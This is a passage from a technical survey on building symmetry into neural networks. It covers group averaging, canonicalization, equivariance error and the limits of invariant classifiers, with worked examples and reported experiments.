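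Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built quarter-turn symmetry into ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The last stage of the original network stores 768 numbers at each position. Their version, ConvNeXt-C4, stores 192 numbers for each of four orientations instead. One step combines neighbouring positions with a 7-by-7 filter, which it rotates to match each orientation. Another mixes the orientations at a single position:

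y[r] = Σ_s W[(s − r) mod 4] x[s].

Here x[s] is the list of 192 numbers for orientation s, and W contains four 192-by-192 matrices, one for each relative rotation. This is the same ring layer, with four positions and 192 channels. It has 147,456 weights, a quarter of the 589,824 in an unrestricted layer that maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers. Other layers apply one shared matrix to each orientation separately, which takes a sixteenth of the weights of an unrestricted layer. The whole network has 8.44 million parameters, compared with 50.32 million in the original.

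### Discarding the pose

If the task is to name an object, the output should not depend on the object's orientation. A network can achieve this by averaging its final responses over all positions and orientations. This invariant readout is the same for a mug and for the same mug upside down, so later steps cannot recover the mug's orientation from it. It is therefore unsuitable if another part of the system needs the mug's pose, for example to grasp it.

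Averaging too early also discards the relative orientation of an object's parts. If a network detects eyes and mouths but discards the orientation of each, it can't tell a normal face from one whose mouth is turned sideways. Cohen and Welling measured the effect on handwritten digits in random orientations. A network that pooled over the four orientations only after its last convolution had a test error of 2.28%, compared with 3.21% for one that pooled after every layer and 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network.

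Hölzl and colleagues compare two final stages for ConvNeXt-C4. The first passes all four orientation lists to an ordinary linear classifier. A quarter-turn of the image moves each list to another position, where the classifier applies different weights, so the predicted label can change. This version classified more accurately than the other, but its accuracy on upright images does not guarantee accuracy on rotated ones.

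The second ending computes a power spectrum, which is exactly invariant but keeps more than the average does. For one channel with values z₀, z₁, z₂ and z₃ in the four orientations, the power spectrum consists of the squared sum and the two quantities

(z₀ − z₂)² + (z₁ − z₃)² and (z₀ − z₁ + z₂ − z₃)².

Shifting every value by one place changes none of these. The patterns (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same average, but the two extra quantities are both 16 for the first pattern and both 0 for the second.

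### Sets and attention

For inputs whose order has no meaning, Zaheer and colleagues propose functions of the form

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the elements x of the set X. A network φ turns each element into a list of numbers, and a second network ρ computes the output from the sum of these lists. Neither network needs any restriction, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

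Zaheer and colleagues prove that every invariant function has this form if the elements come from a countable collection, such as the whole numbers. For whole numbers, let φ(k) = 10⁻ᵏ. The set {2, 5} then has the sum 0.01001, with 1s in the second and fifth decimal places, so ρ can recover the set from the sum and compute any function of it. This encoding doesn't work for real numbers, because there are too many to give each its own decimal place. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) reports that some invariant functions on sets of real numbers don't have this form. However, every continuous invariant function on sets of at most p real numbers does if φ returns p numbers per element.

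For example, with two numbers a and b, φ(x) = (x, x²) gives the sums s₁ = a + b and s₂ = a² + b². These determine the pair, and the larger number is (s₁ + √(2s₂ − s₁²))/2. But if φ(x) = x, the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 2} both have the sum 4, and no choice of ρ can separate them. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) studies when this construction can represent or approximate every continuous function on sets, and calls the space that contains the sum the latent space.

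Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same symmetry unless their designers remove it. Their central operation is attention. It multiplies the features of each element i by three learned matrices to obtain a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, and then computes

y_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j, with α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l/√d),

where d is the length of the queries and keys. All elements share the same three matrices, and both sums run over the whole set. If the elements arrive in another order, each one still gets the same output, and the outputs follow the new order. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, note that a transformer of this kind is permutation-equivariant by construction.

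Word order matters in a sentence, so language models add position encodings, numbers that mark each word's place. Designers leave these out when the input is a set. Brehmer and colleagues left them out when they trained transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide, representing each object's surface as a set of triangles. As a result, even their "non-equivariant" baseline, which had no rotational symmetry, was exactly equivariant under reorderings of the triangles.

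### Rotations in three dimensions

Group convolution needs a separate map for each transformation, so it works best for small finite groups. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) explain in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* that, apart from the rotation groups of flat shapes, the only finite rotation groups in three dimensions are those of the Platonic solids, the largest of which has 60 elements. Designers therefore can't get ever closer to full rotational symmetry by using larger finite groups, as they can in the plane.

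Treating coordinates as ordinary channels also does not work, because rotating before the nonlinearity can give a different result from rotating after it. Lippmann and Hamprecht use the example of the point (1, 1) in the plane and the usual nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The nonlinearity leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and a half-turn then gives (−1, −1). If the half-turn comes first, the nonlinearity turns (−1, −1) into (0, 0).

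One way to make a network invariant under rotations is to give it only quantities that rotations do not change. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2021), in *Scalars are universal*, start from a classical theorem. If a function of vectors v₁, …, v_n returns a number and is invariant under rotations and reflections, then it depends only on the inner products v_i·v_j. The inner products fix all lengths and angles, so they determine the vectors up to a rotation or reflection. For a water molecule, let a and b be the vectors from the oxygen atom to the two hydrogen atoms. An ordinary network whose only inputs are a·a, b·b and a·b is invariant under rotations and reflections for every setting of its weights. It is also invariant under translations, because a and b are differences of positions.

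If the output is a vector, such as a force, Villar and colleagues show that every function equivariant under rotations and reflections has the form

h(v₁, …, v_n) = Σ_t f_t(all inner products) v_t,

with an ordinary function f_t for each input vector. Newton's law of gravity is an example. The pull on a planet is a sum of the vectors to the other bodies, each multiplied by a factor that depends on distance and mass. The formula cannot produce a vector that points out of the plane of a flat molecule. This follows from the stabilizer argument, since a reflection in that plane leaves all the inputs unchanged and must therefore leave the output unchanged too.

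A shape and its mirror image have the same inner products. The difference between them matters for some tasks, since the left-handed and right-handed forms of a drug can act differently in the body. For functions that are invariant under rotations but not reflections, Villar and colleagues add the determinants of sets of three vectors, which change sign under reflection.

The first networks with exact rotational invariance took only distances and angles as inputs. Most networks for molecules work by message passing, in which each atom repeatedly updates its features using messages from its neighbours. As Lippmann and Hamprecht point out, atoms that store only invariant numbers can't send each other directions. Later networks therefore store vectors at each atom alongside ordinary numbers. A layer may combine the vectors in different channels,

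v′_c = Σ_b W_cb v_b,

as long as it uses the same weight W_cb for all three coordinates. Rotating every v_b then rotates every v′_c. For the nonlinearity, the network multiplies a whole vector by a factor that it computes from an invariant number. This changes the vector's length and can reverse it, but the result still rotates with the input.

Vectors alone describe some angular patterns poorly, so many networks also use features of higher degree. A feature of degree l has 2l + 1 components, which mix only with one another under rotation. A degree-0 feature is an ordinary number, and a degree-1 feature is a vector. These networks describe the direction from one atom to another using spherical harmonics Y^(l), fixed functions on the sphere that transform in the same way under rotation.

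Multiplying two features gives a larger collection of numbers, which the network has to sort by degree. Two vectors u and v have nine products of the form u_a v_b. One combination of these is the inner product (degree 0), three form the cross product (degree 1), and the remaining five-dimensional part is a feature of degree 2. The Clebsch–Gordan coefficients C are the fixed numbers that carry out this sorting for any two degrees. The message from atom j to atom i then has components

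m_c = Σ_a Σ_b C_abc f_a R(d) Y_b(direction from j to i),

where f is a feature of atom j and R is a learned function of the distance d between the atoms. A rotation leaves d unchanged and rotates f and Y, and the coefficients C ensure that the message rotates as a feature of its own degree should. Training changes R and the mixing weights but not Y or C, so it can't break the symmetry. These products are expensive. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that the simplest implementation has a cost that grows with the sixth power of the highest degree, though a newer method reduces this to the third power.

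An ordinary transformer can also represent functions with rotational symmetry, but it doesn't enforce this symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues show that when the inputs are the coordinates x_i of points, the attention scores are proportional to x_i·Bx_j, where B is a matrix determined by the query and key weights. Rotating the points changes the scores for most choices of B, but not when B is a multiple of the identity matrix, because the scores are then proportional to inner products.

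### Making any network symmetric

Group averaging requires no special layers. Take any network Φ and a finite group G, and define

Ψ(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g Φ(g⁻¹x).

The new model applies every inverse transformation to the input, runs the network on each result, transforms the outputs back and averages them. For any h in the group, substituting g = hk gives

Ψ(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ_k hk Φ(k⁻¹x) = h Ψ(x),

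so Ψ is equivariant whatever Φ is. For a compact group such as the rotations, an integral replaces the sum.

Averaging a network only after training can make it less accurate. The toy function f₃, which is x² for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, fits its training data perfectly. Its average over changes of sign is ½(f₃(x) + f₃(−x)) = x²/2. This is symmetric but half the correct value, even on the training data, because the average includes f₃'s outputs at negative numbers, which no data constrained. The solution is to train the averaged model Ψ, so that training corrects the combined output.

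Averaging over every transformation is impractical for large groups. Ten elements, for example, have 3,628,800 orderings. Averaging over a random sample takes less computation but makes the symmetry only approximate. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) replaces the full average with an average over a small set of transformations that depends on the input. This set, called a frame and written F(x), must satisfy F(gx) = gF(x). The proof for the full average then still holds, so the symmetry remains exact.

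One way to build a frame for a cloud of points in space is to move the centre of the cloud to the origin and find the three perpendicular axes that describe how the points spread out. Each axis can point in two directions, which gives 2³ = 8 coordinate systems, or four if the frame contains only rotations. The network runs once in each coordinate system. The construction fails if the cloud spreads equally along two of the axes, because those axes are then not unique. A frame must also contain at least as many transformations as the stabilizer of the input, so highly symmetric inputs need large frames.

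Canonicalization uses a single transformation c(x), which carries the chosen representative of an orbit to the input x. The model is

h(x) = c(x) Φ(c(x)⁻¹x).

If c(gx) = g c(x), all inputs on an orbit reach Φ in the same standard pose. *CP²* (2025) uses a second network to learn c and an ordinary pretrained network as Φ. An extra term in the training objective encourages c to choose poses that are common in Φ's training data. If Φ was trained only on upright mugs, for example, c should turn every mug upright, because with an upside-down standard pose Φ would have to extrapolate on every mug.

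### Jumps in the standard pose

Canonicalization can introduce jumps into the output of a smooth network. Suppose a method standardises a set of points in the plane by sorting them from left to right. When one point moves slightly past another, the two swap places in the list. The set has hardly changed, but the ordinary network now receives a very different input and may return a very different output.

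For many groups, every choice of standard form, or canonicalization, is discontinuous. A simple example is the group of shifts of the number line by whole numbers. A canonicalization y maps each x to a representative y(x) that differs from x by a whole number. If y were continuous, this whole number could not jump, so it would be a constant c, and y(x) = x − c. But then y(x + 1) and y(x) would differ by 1, even though x and x + 1 lie on the same orbit and must have the same representative.

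Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no continuous canonicalization exists for reorderings of two or more points in the plane or in space, for rotations of two or more points in the plane, or for rotations of three or more points in space. Small frames don't solve the problem either. For reorderings, the only frame that keeps every continuous network continuous is the whole group.

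If the true function is continuous, the jump is small when Φ is accurate at both standard forms, and a large jump means that Φ has a large error in at least one of them. In a simulation of atoms, even a small jump in energy leaves the force undefined at that point.

Dym and colleagues avoid jumps by averaging over several standard forms with weights that vary smoothly. For reorderings, they sort the points along several directions and give each direction a weight proportional to the smallest gap between points along it. As two points get close to swapping places along a direction, its weight falls to zero, so the swap doesn't affect the output.

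In one test of these methods, an ordinary network learned to classify handwritten digits, each converted from an image to a set of 100 points in random order. Without any invariance, the network reached 25.5% accuracy, and averaging over 25 random orderings gave 22.6%. Sorting the points from left to right raised accuracy to 85.6%. The better of two weighted frames reached 88.7% with 25 samples per prediction, but only 74.2% with one. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) also obtains continuous models, by letting the standard form depend on the network as well as the input.

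Even when a whole molecule is put in a single standard pose, a chemical group that occurs twice in it can still appear to the network in two orientations. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) instead gives each atom its own coordinate system, computed from the input geometry. Before an atom uses a neighbour's message, the network converts any directions in it from the neighbour's coordinates to the atom's own. The network can then apply what it has learned about a chemical group in one orientation to the same group in another orientation within the molecule.

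### Universality and merged orbits

Built-in symmetry should exclude only functions that lack the symmetry. An architecture is universal if, with enough weights, it can approximate every continuous function with the symmetry as closely as desired on any bounded region. Group averaging shows why this is possible. Suppose that f is equivariant, that the group's action on outputs preserves distances, and that an ordinary network Φ is within ε of f on a region that the group maps to itself. Since f(x) = g f(g⁻¹x) for every g,

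‖Ψ(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ (1/|G|) Σ_g ‖g Φ(g⁻¹x) − g f(g⁻¹x)‖ ≤ ε.

The average therefore differs from f by no more than this bound, so a universal network stays universal after averaging. Puny and colleagues prove a similar result for frames. Villar and colleagues show that networks based on inner products are universal, and cite a proof that some networks based on spherical harmonics are too.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A universal architecture also does not fix the output on orbits that contain no training data, such as the one at radius 3 in the ring example.

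An architecture that is not universal may give the same output on two different orbits, whatever its weights. For example, the sum with φ(x) = x is 4 for both {1, 3} and {2, 2}. The power spectrum of a single channel is the same for (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 3, 2), which are mirror images but not rotations of each other.

Networks for graphs are a well-known example. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are connected, and a message-passing network updates each node from its neighbours. In a ring of six nodes, every node has exactly two neighbours, and the same is true in a graph made of two separate triangles. If all twelve nodes start with the same features, they still have equal features after every update. Any invariant readout therefore gives the same output for the two graphs, although no reordering of the nodes turns one into the other. Villar and colleagues note that the graph networks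 used in practice are generally not universal.

Merged orbits affect extrapolation as well as accuracy. If the task is to say whether a graph is connected, the network must be wrong on either the ring or the two triangles, and more data cannot help. If the training data contain only rings, the network can fit them perfectly, but it will also classify the two triangles as connected. The architecture in effect has a larger symmetry than its designers intended, and the true function may not have that symmetry.

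## Do symmetric networks extrapolate in practice?

Researchers test whether built-in symmetry extends predictions beyond the training support by training a network on part of each orbit and testing it on the rest. In the best-known experiments of this kind, published between 2018 and 2021, the symmetric networks generally did well on the part left out of training. The comparisons with ordinary networks are less convincing now, because ordinary networks can do much better with suitable training.

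### Digits and point clouds

*Spherical CNNs* (2018) describes a convolutional network for images on a sphere, whose layers commute with rotations of the sphere. The network trained on handwritten digits projected onto the northern hemisphere, all in the same position. The experimenters then tested it on digits rotated at random, which could lie anywhere on the sphere. It classified 94% of them correctly. An ordinary convolutional network, which treated the sphere as a flat map, got 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

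The ordinary network reached only 23% even when it trained on rotated digits. *SO(3)-Equivariant Neural Networks for Learning from Scalar and Vector Fields on Spheres* (2025) repeated the test with an ordinary network of 1.6 million parameters instead of 68,000 and found that it learned to recognize rotated digits well with suitable data augmentation. However, it still failed on random rotations when its training data contained rotations about only one axis.

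*Vector Neurons* (2021) reports a similar experiment with point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of an object. The networks sorted 12,311 computer models of objects into 40 classes. They trained on objects rotated only about the vertical axis and were tested on objects in any orientation. The symmetric networks store vectors, as some networks for molecules do, but use a different nonlinearity. They compute a direction from the object and remove any part of a vector that points opposite to that direction. The direction rotates with the object, so this step is equivariant too.

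The table shows each network's test accuracy in percent. PointNet and DGCNN are ordinary point-cloud networks, and the prefix VN marks their symmetric versions.

| Task | Network | Trained and tested on limited rotations | Trained on limited, tested on all rotations | Trained and tested on all rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 98 | 11 | 23 |
| Digits | Spherical | 96 | 94 | 95 |
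| Objects | PointNet | 85.9 | 19.6 | 74.7 |
| Objects | VN-PointNet | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| Objects | DGCNN | 90.3 | 33.8 | 88.6 |
| Objects | VN-DGCNN | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

(For the digits, "limited" means no rotation.)

Each VN network is as accurate on unseen rotations as on familiar ones, as the three-premise argument predicts. But VN-PointNet is 8.4 points less accurate than PointNet on familiar rotations. Training DGCNN on all rotations raises its accuracy from 33.8% to 88.6%, which closes most of its gap between familiar and unseen rotations.

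The spherical network's accuracy fell slightly, from 96% to 94%, probably because a computer can store a sphere only as a finite grid of points, which makes the symmetry approximate. The accuracy of another spherical network, by Esteves and colleagues, fell more on the object task, from 88.9% on familiar rotations to 76.7% on unseen ones. So an architecture designed to be symmetric does not always satisfy the second premise.

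Invariance also made some digits harder to tell apart. *Spherical CNNs on Unstructured Grids* (2019) reports that the rotation-invariant network had difficulty distinguishing a 6 from a 9.

### Commands with a new verb

The transformations can also be word swaps. In SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a network must translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. In its "add jump" version, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in many combinations. The test commands combine "jump" with other words, as in "jump twice". Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues note in *Equi-Tuning* (2022) that standard recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, fail this test.

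Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020) that this ability to recombine words is a form of equivariance. Let g be a transformation that turns "walk" into "jump" in commands and WALK into JUMP in actions. An equivariant network h that handles "walk twice" correctly must then also handle "jump twice":

h(jump twice) = h(g · walk twice) = g · h(walk twice) = g · (WALK WALK) = JUMP JUMP.

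Their network scored 99.1% on "add jump". *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) reports 100% for a network that matches each output word to a single input word.

Whether the training data determine an answer depends on the symmetry group. White and Cotterell use a cycle that turns "walk" into "look", "look" into "run", "run" into "jump" and "jump" into "walk". The orbit of "jump after run" then contains "walk after jump", "look after walk" and "run after look". The last two don't contain "jump", so they can appear in the training data. Basu and colleagues use a smaller group that only swaps "jump" with "run". It turns "jump after run" into "run after jump", which also contains "jump", so the swap alone does not determine the answer to either command.

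Swapping verbs also can't make a command longer. Another version of SCAN tests networks on longer action sequences than those in the training data, so the orbits of its test examples contain no training examples. Gordon and colleagues' network scored 15.9% on this version, and White and Cotterell's scored 28.5%. A network by Qian Liu and colleagues, which uses an external memory and learns symbolic rules, scored 100% on both versions.

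To build an equivariant network for SCAN, the designer has to know which words are verbs and which action each one stands for. White and Cotterell call this a key limitation, because nobody has a complete list of which words are interchangeable in ordinary language. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) points out that Lake and Baroni obtained the same verb equivariance in 2023 by automatically adding training examples in which words have different meanings.

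Basu and colleagues made existing recurrent networks symmetric by group averaging, and after further training, these networks were competitive with Gordon and colleagues' network. Averaging takes a lot of computation when several kinds of words can change independently, because the number of runs is the product of the group sizes. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (Baltaji, Basu and Varshney, 2023) proposes a design in which the number of runs grows with the sum of the group sizes instead, although it can represent fewer functions.

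### A world model trained on a 90-degree wedge

Wang's 2026 experiments on exact equivariance used world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. An encoder turns the scene into a list of vectors, called its latent representation, and a predictor computes the next list. One test used PushT, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent pushes a block, and another used three-dimensional point clouds. The training data covered a 90-degree wedge of orientations, and Wang tested the other orientations by rotating held-out examples.

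Wang divides the error in the worst unseen range of orientations by the error in the training range. This ratio was 1.00 for the equivariant models in both tests. For larger ordinary networks without rotation augmentation, the median ratio over five training runs was 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three.

Exact equivariance guarantees a ratio of 1.00 even for an untrained network, so the measured 1.00 is not evidence about learning. As Wang explains, the measurement checks the implementation. A programming mistake that broke the symmetry of the encoder or the predictor could have changed the ratio. The ordinary network's ratio was an empirical result, because no theorem determines how such a network behaves outside the wedge.

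The test also assumed that a rotated scene evolves as a rotated copy of the original. Otherwise, the rotated examples would not be a fair test. Wang checked this separately for PushT and found that the simulator is rotationally symmetric to within 0.00002 pixels in the interior of the workspace.

The equivariant models were only moderately accurate. Their squared error was 26% of that of predicting no change in two dimensions and 23% in three, in every orientation. In one training run, the ordinary network's error in three dimensions rose from 31% inside the wedge to 528% outside it. In two dimensions it rose from 114% to 1,570%, so the ordinary network was already worse than predicting no change on the orientations it had trained on. (Wang warns that these percentages are not directly comparable between models, because each model measures errors in its own latent representation.)

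On PushT, the ordinary network still predicted the agent's own nearly linear motion accurately outside the wedge, with an error of at most 9%, but its error for the block's direction rose from 77% to 233%. The equivariant model's error for the block's direction was 56% everywhere, which is lower but still large.

Wang also used 1,240 recorded movements of real robot arms, whose grippers mostly pointed downwards. Both models were accurate on the original orientations (errors of 0.3% and 0.4%). On randomly rotated copies of the recordings, the equivariant model's error stayed the same and the ordinary network's grew by a factor of 11.4. The models only had to predict the gripper's next position and orientation from its current ones and the commanded movement, which is easier than predicting what happens to an object the gripper pushes.

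An ordinary network trained on rotated copies is a fairer baseline. In Wang's tests, such augmentation reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

### How image networks lose their symmetry

Wang's networks obey their symmetry to within rounding error, but most image networks do not. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 photographs by a single pixel, which people would not notice, and counted how often the predicted label changed. When they shifted the crop, the label changed for 6% to 7% of the images in three common networks. When they shrank the photograph and moved it within a black frame, the rate rose to 18% to 20% for the same networks, and in some other tests it was close to 30%.

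The main cause is subsampling. To save computation, networks repeatedly reduce the resolution of their internal maps, for example by keeping only every second position. The spacing between the positions kept is called the stride. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with the signal

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Max-pooling, a common operation, splits a signal into pairs and keeps the larger number from each. It turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal first moves by one place, with the last number wrapping around to the front, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. These outputs are not shifted copies of each other, and their averages differ, so averaging over positions at the end of the network can't restore the invariance.

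A layer with stride 2 is still equivariant under shifts by even numbers of pixels, because moving the signal by two places moves the output by one. The strides of successive layers multiply, and in one network that Azulay and Weiss examined, their product was 60. That network is guaranteed to be exactly equivariant only under shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in both directions, or one in every 3,600 whole-pixel shifts.

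Signal-processing engineers call the underlying problem aliasing. A grid can represent a wave only if it has more than two samples per cycle. On a coarser grid, the wave looks like a longer one, which may move in the opposite direction from the original. This is also why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards.

The standard remedy, anti-aliasing, is to blur a signal before subsampling it. In Zhang's example, taking the larger of each pair of neighbours at every position gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Replacing each number by a weighted average of itself (weight 1/2) and its two neighbours (weight 1/4 each) gives

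0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75.

Keeping every second number now gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, depending on the starting point. The two outputs still differ, but both average 0.75, so a network that averages over positions would get the same result from both.

Blurring before each subsampling step made ResNet50, a widely used image network, more likely to give the same label to two shifted versions of an image. This consistency rose by up to 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 from doubling the number of layers. Accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although Zhang had expected that it might fall. Azulay and Weiss still describe this kind of blurring, called anti-aliasing, as at best a partial solution.

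One reason is that nonlinearities cause aliasing too. Replacing negative numbers with zero commutes with shifts by whole pixels, but it puts sharp corners into smooth waves that the grid may be too coarse to represent. A shift by half a pixel can then change the output even in a network without subsampling. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) restores exact symmetry for whole-pixel shifts by choosing which positions to keep based on the signal's values. In Zhang's example, the network would compare 0, 1, 0, 1 with 1, 1, 1, 1 and keep the one with the larger values, however the signal had moved. The paper's experiments used images that wrap around at the edges.

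For real photographs, networks usually add a border of zeros instead, so that filters also work at the edges. Suppose a filter adds three neighbouring pixels in a row of ones. The result is 3 in the middle of the row but only 2 at each end, because one of the three pixels is a padded zero. If a second layer does the same, the numbers at the left end become 5, 8, 9, 9 and so on. The edge therefore affects pixels further into the image with every layer. Kayhan and van Gemert showed in 2020 that convolutional networks can use such edge effects to learn where in an image an object is. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) makes an image-comparison network less sensitive to shifts by using a different kind of convolution and wider padding.

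Rotations have a similar problem with the pixel grid. A quarter-turn maps a square grid onto itself, but after a 45-degree turn most pixels fall between grid points, and the software has to estimate their values from neighbouring pixels. A layer can therefore be exactly symmetric under the four quarter-turns but only approximately symmetric under other rotations.

Vision transformers, which apply attention to images, first cut the image into square patches. This has the same effect as a convolution with a large stride. They also attach a position encoding to each patch, as language models do with words. Without the encoding, moving an image by exactly one patch would only reorder the patches, apart from those at the edges. Adding the encoding means that even this limited symmetry is no longer built in.

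### Measuring equivariance error

Equivariance error, the difference between h(gx) and g h(x), depends on which transformations the experimenter chooses. For example, tests that shift images by whole pixels do not detect the aliasing that nonlinearities cause.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the effect of an infinitesimally small transformation instead. Let g_t be a transformation that grows smoothly with t, such as a rotation by the angle t, with g₀ leaving everything unchanged. The Lie derivative of a model h at the input x is

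Lh(x) = d/dt [g_t⁻¹ h(g_t x)] at t = 0.

If h is equivariant, the expression in brackets is always h(x), so its derivative is zero. For example, rotating the point (a, b) by t turns its first coordinate into a cos t − b sin t. A model that returns the first coordinate has the Lie derivative −b, so it isn't rotation-invariant. The model a² + b² has a Lie derivative of zero everywhere. Gruver and colleagues summarise the error in one number, the local equivariance error, by squaring the length of the Lie derivative, dividing by the number of outputs and averaging over a dataset. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts this measure to networks meant to work at any sampling frequency.

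The Lie derivative also makes it possible to find the layers responsible. If a network applies the layer h₁ and then h₂, the chain rule gives

L(h₂∘h₁)(x) = Lh₂(h₁(x)) + J Lh₁(x),

where the matrix J describes how h₂ responds to small changes in its input. Each layer therefore contributes its own error, which later layers may amplify or reduce. In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to subsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the largest single contribution came from cutting the image into patches.

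They then compared 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate models tended to have lower equivariance error, and at the same accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers. Larger models, more data and better training methods often reduced the error by more than Zhang's blurring did. These classifiers therefore largely learn their symmetry under small shifts, even the convolutional networks, which were designed to have translation symmetry.

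Learned symmetry may not extend beyond the training data. Gruver and colleagues found that equivariance error was higher on test photographs than on training photographs, and higher still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The increase was similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

A low local equivariance error is also limited evidence that a network extrapolates, because it describes only small transformations of inputs from a particular dataset. Suppose a model should be rotation-invariant, but its output can change by up to 0.01 for each degree of rotation. A half-turn could then change the output by as much as 1.8. Ruling out a large change would require knowing that the derivative is small along the whole path from the upright object to the inverted one, including at orientations that never occur in the dataset. Applying the large transformations directly is therefore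 a better test of extrapolation.

Other measures track how symmetry changes from layer to layer. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) compares a layer's responses to an image and to a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy. The equivariance score is high if a linear map can recover one set of responses from the other, and the invariance score is high if the responses also stay aligned. In an 18-layer convolutional network, the equivariance score started at about 0.95 and fell in deeper layers, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Early layers preserve information about position that later layers partly discard. But a high equivariance score does not establish the second premise of the extrapolation argument, because the score allows any linear map and the argument requires the output to change in one particular way.

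### Asymmetric components

If any part of a system lacks the symmetry, the guarantee no longer covers the whole system. *Vector Neurons* reports an experiment on a system in which an encoder summarises a set of surface points and a decoder reconstructs the object from the summary. Training used objects in a single orientation, and testing used random orientations. The average overlap between the reconstruction and the real object was 69.3% when both parts had rotational symmetry, but 31.0% when only the decoder did. That is almost the same as the 30.9% for a system with no rotational symmetry.

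A part of the system other than a neural network may break the symmetry. Wang controlled the agent with a planner that tries out many possible actions in a trained PushT model and chooses the most promising. The original planner limited the horizontal and vertical parts of each action separately. If each limit is 1, an action along one axis can have a length of at most 1, but a diagonal action can reach √2 ≈ 1.41. The planner can therefore take larger actions in some directions than in others, so rotating the whole task by 45 degrees changes what it can do.

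Wang replaced this limit with a circular one and made the planner's random search rotate with the task. With the equivariant model, the final errors in the block's angle then differed by less than 0.0001 degrees in 48 pairs of original and rotated tasks. With an ordinary model and the same planner, the error was 3.7 degrees larger on average in the rotated tasks. With the original planner, the equivariant model's average difference was still close to zero (−0.7 degrees, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 1.0), but the difference in individual pairs was as large as 34 degrees, even though the model was exactly as symmetric as with the modified planner.

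## What happens when the assumed symmetry is wrong

The extrapolation argument requires the true function to have the same symmetry as the model. A rotation-invariant digit classifier must give an upside-down 6 the same label as an upright one, but an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The classifier therefore makes measurable mistakes if the data contain 9s, but without 9s the data provide no evidence that the assumption is false.

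### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify every pair of an input x and a transformation g separately. Let p be the probability density of the data, and let p(x) > 0, so that x can occur. The model's symmetry at x under g is

- correct if p(gx) > 0 and f(gx) = g f(x)
- incorrect if p(gx) > 0 and f(gx) ≠ g f(x)
- extrinsic if p(gx) = 0.

In a collection of upright digits, invariance under half-turns is correct for an 8, incorrect for a 6, and extrinsic for a 4, which is not a digit when upside down. The category for a given input can also change with the transformation. Invariance under quarter-turns is extrinsic for the 6, because no digit in the collection lies on its side.

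A symmetry is extrinsic if it turns inputs that occur in the data into inputs that don't, whether or not the symmetry holds in reality. For example, if a dataset contains only upright mugs, an upside-down mug is outside the dataset but is still a mug. Turning a 6 upside down in a dataset without 9s also produces an input outside the dataset, but the result is no longer a 6.

### One label per orbit

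An invariant classifier gives the same label to every input on an orbit. If the correct labels there differ, it can do no better than choose the most common one, and it is then wrong about all the other inputs on the orbit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the probability of those other inputs the total dissent of the orbit:

k(orbit) = the minimum, over all labels y, of the probability of inputs on the orbit whose correct label is not y.

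Adding up the orbits gives a lower bound on the classification error,

error ≥ Σ k(orbit),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. More training data cannot push the error below this bound, and neither can a larger network.

Suppose 6s make up 12% of the data and 9s make up 8%, and half-turns exchange them. If both digits occur on every such orbit in the ratio 12 to 8, the best invariant classifier labels them all as 6s. It gets every 9 wrong, so it misclassifies at least 8% of all inputs. The bound can be lower if the ratio varies between orbits. For example, one group of orbits could contain 6s worth 10% of the data and 9s worth 2%, while the remaining orbits contain 6s worth 2% and 9s worth 6%. The best invariant classifier would then label the first group "6" and the second "9", with an error of 2% + 2% = 4%.

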